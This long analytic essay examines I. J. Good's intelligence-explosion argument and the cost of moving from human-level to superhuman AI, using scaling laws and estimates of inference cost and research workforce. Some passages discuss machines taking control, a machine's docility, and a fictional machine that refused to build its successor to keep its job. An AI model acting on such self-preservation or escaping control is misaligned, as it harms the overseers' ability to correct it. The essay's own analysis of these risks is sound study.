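# Would superhuman AI follow cheaply from human-level AI, and could humans control it?

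## The argument and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives its own progress so fast that years of advances happen in months or less. The British mathematician Irving John Good, who named it, worked as a statistician alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they talked there about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. About twenty years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) stated the argument in a single paragraph that writers on the subject still use as their starting point.

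Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the first such machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

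Only part of this follows from the definition. A machine that surpasses people at everything surpasses them at machine design, so it can design one better machine, but an explosion requires that step to repeat. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left the repetition implicit. The first system must build a second, the second must build a third, and each must be a better builder than the last. The definition doesn't settle how much better each system will be or how soon it will arrive. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points to a machine's ability and every later redesign adds half as much as the previous one. The machine then keeps improving forever but never gains more than twenty points in total. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he was assuming that the gains do not shrink like this.

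### Double the cost

Good's paragraph begins with a machine already far above the best human minds, but he still had to explain why anyone would pay for one. He did so in a reply to B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer who later became Lord Bowden. In August 1962 Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary human ability would cost a fortune and do only what an employer could hire a person to do. But if someone could build it, he thought it "fairly probable" that "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence", which an employer could not get by hiring a person.

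Good offered no calculation for the figure. His reasons are clearer in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), an earlier chapter for an anthology of scientific speculation. He observed that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, and inferred that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but that "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then reach the level of the baby Newton and better. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

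The guess that superhuman AI would follow cheaply from human-level AI rests on an analogy with evolution, which did nearly all of its work before reaching the human level and then had only a short distance to go from an ordinary person to a genius. In 1962, the estimated extra cost of going beyond ordinary human-level AI was a small percentage. By 1965, the estimate was that the cost would double, but for a machine far beyond Newton rather than one equal to him.

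Good noted a possible flaw in a footnote. A brain with too many neurons might become too hard to organise, as firms and countries can when they grow too large, and this might be why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred bodily explanations. The human neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, and a bigger head would make the body top-heavy. Neither limit need apply to a machine. He judged it "odds on", though not certain, that machine intelligence had no ceiling near the human level.

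Good estimated in the 1965 paper that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron. At that price, doubling the spending buys roughly twice as many neurons. A few paragraphs later he mentioned an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. The whale estimate counts against the guess, because if extra neurons alone were enough, whales should be more intelligent than people by Good's own figures. The extra money would also have to buy a better design, and Good did not say how much it would cost to discover one.

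### Earlier versions

Turing had already raised the prospect of machines overtaking people in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine to think for you. He expected that once machine thinking had begun, it would not take long to outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, he argued, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

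Turing's machines grow cleverer through conversation. Good added the feedback loop, in which machines design machines, and cited his own book review, also from 1951, for the idea. He described the loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM research report on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He wrote that a machine that is good enough can start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Good also addressed control in this early version of the argument. He wrote that the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

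### A value with an uncertain sign

Because the first ultraintelligent machine would be very expensive, Good estimated what it would be worth. C. F. Carter had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good used that figure as a unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, a million times as much, or £100 million billion. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a millikeynes, £100 million, which at the exchange rate of the day was less than one per cent of what his artificial neurons would cost. Even so, the machine's possible value was a billion times the £100 million, so a very small chance of success would justify the spending.

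Good warned that "the sign is uncertain" in this calculation. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant, in which case its enormous value would be negative. He did the calculation only for a positive value. If the value is negative, the same arithmetic implies that even a very small chance of disaster justifies great expense to avoid it. Good also wondered whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people ought to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete.

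In 1965 Good was mostly hopeful. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat links this view to the Cold War. On his reading, people faced dangers that only better thinking could remove, and Good had already seen computing machines help win a war. Barrat also notes that people who quote the famous paragraph usually leave out both this opening and the proviso about docility.

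In his proviso, Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to tell people how to control it, and he did not claim to know how himself. That works only if the machine is already honest and willing to accept restraint, before anyone has a method for making it so. Its owners would also need some way to check advice from a machine far cleverer than they are. In the paper, Good wrote little about how a machine would become docile, except that he expected people to teach it much as they teach a child, with positive and negative reinforcement.

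Good saw rivalry between countries as a further difficulty, and he grew more pessimistic about it. In 1962 he wanted the world to end up with a single such machine under the control of the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. By 1998 he had lost that confidence. That year he wrote a biographical note for an award from the Computer Society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. In the note, which Barrat quotes, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over.

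The evidence for this change of mind is thin but direct. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of some thirty years, who had also told him that Good had changed his view. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good gives up the hope that people would stay in charge, for political reasons, but does not retract his claims about cost or speed.

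### What the terms mean for present systems

Good pictured a single machine with a single price, its parts perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. He was wrong about the radio, but he also expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by reinforcement and handle ordinary language easily, which is close to what AI companies now build. An artificial neural network is a program made of many connected simple units. Each connection has a number for its strength, and those numbers store what the network has learned.

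Training sets the numbers. The developer feeds the network a vast quantity of text and other data, or gives it problems to attempt, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers after each batch to make the next output slightly better. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the length of a large training run at three months or more. Training is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once per model.

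Running a model, also called inference, means using it after training. Each use takes some calculation but costs far less than training. When the company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it charged $8 for each million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads and $40 for each million that it writes, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Customers who pay double get the same model at two and a half times the speed, but it is no more intelligent.

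The split between training and running weakens Bowden's remark, which is persuasive if each machine costs as much as the first. A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so a developer that has paid for one artificial expert can run as many as its hardware can support. The split also makes Good's guess ambiguous. "Double the cost" could mean the cost of training a better model, of running one for longer on each problem, or of the research that finds a better method, and these need not rise together.

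Compute means the hardware that trains and runs AI, or the amount of calculation it performs. Companies can build more capable systems by adding compute or by using the same compute better. The second is called software progress, and it comes from improved algorithms, data and methods. Chan and colleagues stress that software improvements can take effect faster. New hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a developer can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists. They therefore focus on the possibility of an explosion through software alone. In 1962, Good had imagined asking his machine for a successor that was both larger and more economical, which covers both adding compute and using it better.

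Recursive self-improvement is broader than an intelligence explosion. Ord uses the term for any process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, even if people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fade. One of his small early examples is an AI system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's calculation. The "self" can be more than one machine. Good had come across a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

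### Five premises

With these terms the argument comes apart into five claims.

1. People can build human-level AI, meaning a machine that does the intellectual work in question about as well as a skilled person. For the feedback loop, the work that matters most is AI research.
2. A modest further outlay makes that machine superhuman, so that it far surpasses the best people across most intellectual work. Good's figure for the total was double the cost.
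3. The machine can then improve its successors, with people contributing little or nothing.
4. Each gain in ability outruns the growing difficulty of the next.
5. People can still control the result.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. If superhuman ability cost a hundred times as much as human-level ability, Good would have been wrong about the cost, but an explosion could still happen. Chan and colleagues describe a loop that needs no superhuman machine at the start. AI systems take over a growing share of research, that research produces better systems, and those systems add to the research workforce. Many human-level AI researchers might then do the work needed for the step that Good expected to be cheap. An explosion depends more heavily on the fourth claim. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the machines' growing ability does not make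 up for it, AI keeps improving but the acceleration fades.

Even without an intelligence explosion, a superhuman machine that arrived after fifty years of steady work would pose Good's problem of control, though people would have had longer to prepare. Human control also requires more than the ability to stop the machines. A company might be able to stop any of its systems at will while most people lost their ability to earn a living or to influence their governments.

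Good's dates for the first claim were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the century ended. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems as of December 2026 complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) calls the newest of these systems "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

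## What counts as human-level and superhuman

Mollick and Epoch AI can both be right about the newest systems, because the meaning of "human-level" depends on which work and which people it refers to. Good's second claim, that modest further spending turns a human-level machine into a superhuman one, also depends on this, because the size of the step varies with where it starts and ends.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by the research group AI Impacts, sets a much higher bar for human-level AI, requiring that systems together match people at virtually every task. No single person could meet that standard,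 since nobody is at once a first-rate surgeon, lawyer and physicist. A machine that only just met it would already surpass every individual in breadth, which is much of what Good hoped to get for the extra money.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that human level marks anything in nature and call it a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. For example, people stopped treating chess as a supreme test of intellect once machines had mastered it. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, and it is unclear why that mixture should be the standard. A machine on its way to superhuman ability must pass human level somewhere, but that point may be no more special than the three-quarter mark of a climb.

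Human level would be an important threshold if it were close to the maximum possible ability. The technology writer Kevin Kelly asks in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) what evidence shows that people are not already at that maximum. They are at or near it on some tasks, as AI Impacts points out: people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a machine could hardly do better at choosing lunch from a menu. Go, however, leaves plenty of room above the best people. Brains are also slower than computer chips, since neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and a chip runs through about two billion cycles in that time. These are reasons to expect room above human level in general, but they don't show how expensive it would be to go beyond it.

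### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that shaped much of the later debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that superhuman ability could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises them as speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. Bostrom's example, which *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes, is a software copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, four years of work would take about three and a half hours. On a much smaller scale, customers can already pay extra for a faster Claude Fable 5.2.

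A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. It does best at work that splits into parts that the members can solve in parallel and check independently. For example, a thousand copies of a programming model could each look for faults in a different part of a large program.

Quality superintelligence means being able to do intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice. The gap between people and chimpanzees is roughly of this kind, since no number of chimpanzees would prove a theorem, however long they had. Better quality is more than greater speed, even though a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any computation by hand. Kelly, who is skeptical of superintelligence, notes that all computation is equivalent only with unlimited memory and time, which nobody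 has.

A developer with a human-level model can add hardware to run it faster or to run more copies. Doubling the hardware gives at best about twice the speed or twice as many copies, which is well short of Good's machine that far surpasses the cleverest person. To get that machine for double the cost, the developer would also need a better model.

### From AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++

Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument with three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. "Soon" means within decades, and each premise assumes that no war, ban or loss of interest prevents people or machines from using their abilities.

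His case for the step from AI to AI+ turns on how people will have made the AI. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. The argument then runs:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

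The last two lines follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Some methods of creating human-level intelligence don't extend beyond human level. Biological reproduction is one. If people have better sex, Chalmers writes, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". Brain emulation, which simulates a brain neuron by neuron, has the same weakness, because a more faithful emulation is only a closer copy of the same mind. He expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to extend, since engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning procedure. If emulation came first, he thinks it would help researchers find a method that does extend.

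One could object that human intelligence is a peak with no easy way to improve on it, or that people's ability to create intelligence happens to stop at their own level. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible. But he allows decades for the step and doesn't estimate its cost. An improvement that took twenty years and a hundred times the money would be consistent with his conclusion but would contradict Good's guess.

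AI+ would lead to AI++ through repeated improvement. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some ratio, and each system can build a successor that is better by the same ratio, the gains compound. At 10 per cent per generation, they would reach a hundred times human intelligence, Chalmers's illustrative threshold for superintelligence, in forty-nine generations. This assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is always proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. The thesis makes explicit Good's unstated assumption that the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next.

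Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he leans towards the thesis. He argues that small differences in design ability can have large effects. His example is that Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This single comparison between humans is little evidence about the tenth generation of machines.

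### Where imitation stops

Language models begin with a method that looks much like emulation. The developer trains a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. A perfect predictor would continue each passage exactly as its author did, so this training doesn't reward the model for making a better argument than the author's. The model can still exceed any one person in breadth and speed, because it learns from doctors, lawyers and poets at once and writes faster than all of them. But imitation gives it no target for an idea that nobody has written down.

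Go is a cleaner test of a method that uses no human examples. The rules alone decide who has won, so a program can learn by playing against itself. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that in October DeepMind revealed a version trained only through self-play, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. The new version had passed human level without studying any human games.

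Developers can apply the idea beyond games wherever they can check results. They give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with automatic tests, and reinforce the attempts that pass. Because the check does not depend on how well people do the task, the method has no built-in limit at human level. But some results take much longer to check than others. A programmer can find out in minutes whether code works, while a scientist may need years to learn whether a line of research was worth starting. Chalmers's extendibility premise is therefore much more likely to hold for work that can be checked quickly.

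### One scale or many

I. J. Good thought that only a small step separates an ordinary baby from a baby Newton. The best-known illustration of this intuition is in *My Childhood Role Model* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two close together, and the scale continues far to the right. In everyday life, the scale seems to run only from the village idiot to Einstein.

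AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes and rejects an inference that people draw from such a picture. They reason that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the human range must be narrow, and AI development will probably cross it "in a blink". But similar designs can differ greatly in how hard they are to build, as AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but adding a random part would not necessarily make it better. Harmful mutations may account for much of the variation among people in the same way. A brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but an engineer who had built a brain-dead brain would still be far from building a healthy one. This reply removes the support that Good's guess drew from the similarity between ordinary babies and Newton, though the guess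 could still be true.

Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because he thinks minds can't be ranked on a single scale. He notes that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar but more careful case. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and relate this to a definition the AI researcher François Chollet gave in 2019. To turn that ability into a single number, somebody must decide how much each goal and environment counts. They write that one formula might give a machine a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula would give a very different score.

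This objection weakens "human-level" more than "superhuman". A machine that beats every person at every task on a list ranks above them however the tasks are weighted, so Good's definition needs no common scale. A machine that is better at some tasks and worse at others can rank above or below a person depending on the weights, and every machine on the way to meeting Good's definition is like that. Kelly doubts that any machine will ever beat people at everything. He observes that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical feat. That is a fair point against Good's wording, but a machine could be worse than people at many tasks and still far surpass the best of them across most intellectual work.

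Chalmers also offers a version of his argument that doesn't need a general scale. It needs one ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can build still better programmers, and skill at reasoning rises with skill at programming, both will grow. He admits that the strength of the links is an open question. They may be stronger for science than for wisdom, in which case scientific ability would grow much faster than wisdom.

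### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has collected dates for AI's progress through the range of human performance on several tasks. The fullest record is *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which runs from 1957, when a program played at about beginner strength, to 2006, when the program Rybka's rating of 2902 passed the 2851 of Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human at the time. The computer Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match did not prove that it was the stronger player overall. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) covers a strategy video game, and AI Impacts (2020) also gives a figure for ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into categories.

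| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | about 49 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur to world class | about 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any person | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | about 3 years |

Except on ImageNet, AI took a while to cross the range of human skill. But most of these crossings start at beginner level, while Good's second claim starts with a machine that is already as good as a skilled person, and the remaining distance can be short. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, four games to one. Chess programs improved more slowly,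 climbing from a rating of 1300 to 2800 in roughly forty years. At that average pace, getting from 2200, about where professional play begins, to Kasparov's level would take about seventeen years.

Chess programs also kept improving after they surpassed humans. By July 2020 the best one had a rating of 3558, 676 points above the highest rating any human has reached. If human and machine ratings are comparable, the standard formula predicts that the program would score about 98 per cent of the available points in games against a human with that record rating.

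But years are a poor measure of cost, because computers became vastly cheaper over those decades and the number of people working on each game changed. Most of the cases are also games, which may not be typical. The record is good evidence against a general rule that machines cross the whole human range almost at once, but it doesn't show whether doubling the budget for a professional-level chess program in, say, 1990 would have bought a superhuman one.

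### Forecasting and mathematics

Forecasting is a more recent case and less like a game. On the platform Metaculus, people and AI programs ("bots") give probabilities for questions that will soon be settled, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 lead is indistinguishable from luck (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had more than doubled in the half-year before it collapsed, so the bots did not catch up steadily.

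It is too early to say whether forecasting bots will quickly surpass people or stay near human level for some time. The change between spring and summer was small enough to be noise, and four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the team of the best ten bots did, so adding more bots made the team worse.

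Assessments from outside Metaculus differ on whether AI matches the best human forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* states its conclusion in its title; superforecasters are people with exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees. In its work for clients, the company has not found language models equal to its own Superforecasters, though it calls the sample small. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead no longer appears in Wilson's figures. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks the best models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. Good Judgment and de Neufville both have a stake in the answer, since the company has its own forecasters to defend and he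 works with an AI forecasting company.

AI has improved faster at mathematics. In June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions right in a test by the First Proof project (Howlett, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, 2026). For the October round, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) used problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions, so that no model could recall them. About thirty referees gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution.

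Benjamin Todd predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September, as he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, which the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Specialists had failed to solve it for thirty-five years, so the proof is superhuman in quality. The ability is still patchy, however. Retraction Watch reported that month that another batch of OpenAI manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The model had been given about 4,000, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

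### Uneven ability

Much intellectual work can't be checked the way a computer checks a formal proof or events eventually settle a forecast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues call these first results and plan to repeat the test with better models. The rejections also don't show how far the papers fell short. But the outcome fits Epoch AI's experience with real tasks from its office, and it is what one would expect if learning from checked results is how models surpass people.

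Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "strange intelligence." A system with strange intelligence is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and can show brilliant insight and make absurd errors within the same domain. They warn that neither an obvious blunder nor an excellent test score shows conclusively whether a system has general intelligence.

If "human-level" means matching skilled people at every kind of intellectual work, a machine of this kind reaches human level only when its weakest skill does. By then it will be far ahead of people at mathematics and probably at much else. Good's second claim, that the last step is cheap, would then be right, but only because most of the money had already been spent on bringing the weak skills up to standard.

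If "human-level" refers to one field at a time, whether superhuman AI follows easily from human-level AI has to be judged separately for each field. Go programs took six months to get from professional level to the top, and chess programs took perhaps seventeen years. Forecasting bots have only just reached human level. AI has not yet reached it in open-ended research, and self-play offers no obvious way to get there, because research has no rules like those of Go to determine which idea wins.

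## What greater ability costs once a human-level machine exists

A company that already has a human-level model can spend more to run more copies, run each copy faster, let each copy think longer about a problem, or train a larger model. I. J. Good's "double the cost" buys something different in each case.

AI companies measure and sell this work in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Three English words make about four tokens. The model writes one token at a time and runs a new calculation through its network for each. It also reasons in tokens before it answers, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of how much thinking it has done.

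The simplest way to buy more ability is to run more copies of the machine. Twice the hardware runs twice as many copies, which do twice as much work if the work divides neatly among them.

Speed is sometimes a better bargain than more copies, since customers who pay double for Claude Fable 5.2 get more than double the speed. But while extra chips can keep adding copies, beyond some point they no longer make a single copy faster, because the model needs the earlier tokens before it can choose the next one.

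### Why running costs so much less than training

Writing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for every number in the active part of the network. On that basis, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Training processes trillions of tokens and takes about three times as many operations for each one, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each number.

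The computation needed to train a model on 15 trillion tokens would let the finished model write 45 trillion tokens, or about eleven billion answers of 4,000 tokens each. One answer therefore takes very little computation compared with training, but all the answers together take a substantial amount. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was sending about four billion messages a day by September 2025. It also estimated that OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its hardware to run models and the rest for training and experiments.

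When a training run ends, the developer still has the chips. If the run in this example took ninety days, those chips could then generate up to half a trillion tokens a day, though probably fewer, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training. The chips are available for this only until the developer starts another training run or sells their capacity to customers.

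### From tokens to researchers

Chan and colleagues convert such capacity into an effective research workforce, the number of skilled human researchers whose work the running AI systems could match. They divide the tokens a developer can produce in a day by the tokens needed to do one day of a researcher's work. They estimate that OpenAI alone can produce about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. They base the tokens needed for a researcher's day on a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

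10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

The result is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher-day to take a tenth or ten times as many tokens, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. By the same calculation, the hardware from the ninety-day training run could support up to a million. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 writes, so a researcher-day of 500,000 tokens costs $20.

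Their method follows Epoch AI, which estimated seven million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is wide because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in eight hours, but on a set of software tasks GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what takes a person eight hours. Another method, which compares the hardware with the amount of calculation a human brain might perform, gives only about 100,000 workers.

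The benchmark figure may also be too low, because it counts only what the models wrote in the time allowed, and a model might have to write far more to match a good researcher's day. People who work with present agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do use far more tokens. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using over $600 of tokens a day at list prices, and that the 90th percentile was over $7,000. If spent entirely on written tokens at Fable 5.2's price, those amounts would buy 15 million and 175 million tokens.

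| Tokens per researcher-day | Where the figure comes from | Researchers supported by 10^13 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 42 million |
| 500,000 | Research benchmark | 20 million |
| 5 million | Ten times the benchmark | 2 million |
| 15 million | $600 of written tokens | 670,000 |
| 175 million | $7,000 of written tokens | 57,000 |

The bottom two rows are probably too pessimistic. Part of the money pays for reading, and the heaviest users run many agents at once. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents run for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. Yet even 57,000 is several times the total staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000 in 2025.

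All five rows assume that OpenAI would turn away its customers and use the hardware for research. They also assume, as Chan and colleagues say their own estimate does, that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than a present one. If it cost ten times as much, every number in the last column would be a tenth as large, and the bottom one would be smaller than the companies' present staff. I find the middle rows more believable than those at either end, but the estimate is stronger evidence for "a great many" than for any particular number.

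### Longer thinking

Money can also buy more tokens for a single problem, so that the model can reason for longer before it answers, or make several attempts and keep the best. If it solves a kind of problem one time in ten, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 19 per cent with two independent attempts and 65 per cent with ten. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. They don't help with a problem that the model never solves, and Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that models fail at however much compute they use.

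Better training can replace much of this spending. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes how Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI compared two models on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The newer model matched the older one's score of 27 per cent with about 5 million tokens, nearly 90 per cent fewer than the older model had needed eight months before.

### A larger training run

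Good wanted a machine that was better, and the most direct way to get one is to train a larger model on more data. Scaling laws describe what that buys. They are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and measuring each model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a small power of the training compute C:

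loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Under this law, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 per cent. Each 10 per cent reduction in the loss requires multiplying the compute by about 8.2, so two successive reductions require about 68 times the original amount.

A larger model also costs more to run. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. A developer who does this with twice the training compute gets a model about 1.4 times as large, which costs about 1.4 times as much per token to run.

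None of this refutes Good, because loss is not the same as ability. A slightly better predictor may solve a problem that the previous model could not solve, and nobody knows what difference in loss separates a competent scientist from a great one. But the scaling laws give no reason to expect a doubling to cover that difference.

They also hold the training method fixed, but methods improve. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software progress alone doubles the efficiency of training compute about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a better model that would cost eight times as much to train today as the present one could be trained for the present model's cost in thirteen or fourteen months. Good's figure left out what the developer spends on the research that lowers the cost.

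Doubling spending on compute is not a large increase by the industry's standards. OpenAI's spending on compute grew from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Its models improved over that year, but its methods did too, so we can't tell what the extra money alone would have achieved.

### Falling prices for the same ability

Once a model reaches a given level of ability, other models soon match it for much less money. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price of matching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 86 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88 per cent at $0.18 per million tokens, about one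 two-hundredth of the price.

Other measurements also show prices falling steeply, but at different rates. The LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* covers two programming benchmarks, and that rate is about 64-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics tests. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Du's rates are probably lower because they track prices for a class of models that improves over time, rather than the price of reaching a fixed score.

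Even if the price falls only 9-fold a year, it halves in under four months. A company with a fixed budget could then run two human-level machines instead of one. At that rate it could run a hundred after about two years, and at 900-fold a year it could do so after eight months. Epoch AI warns that the steepest falls are recent and may not last.

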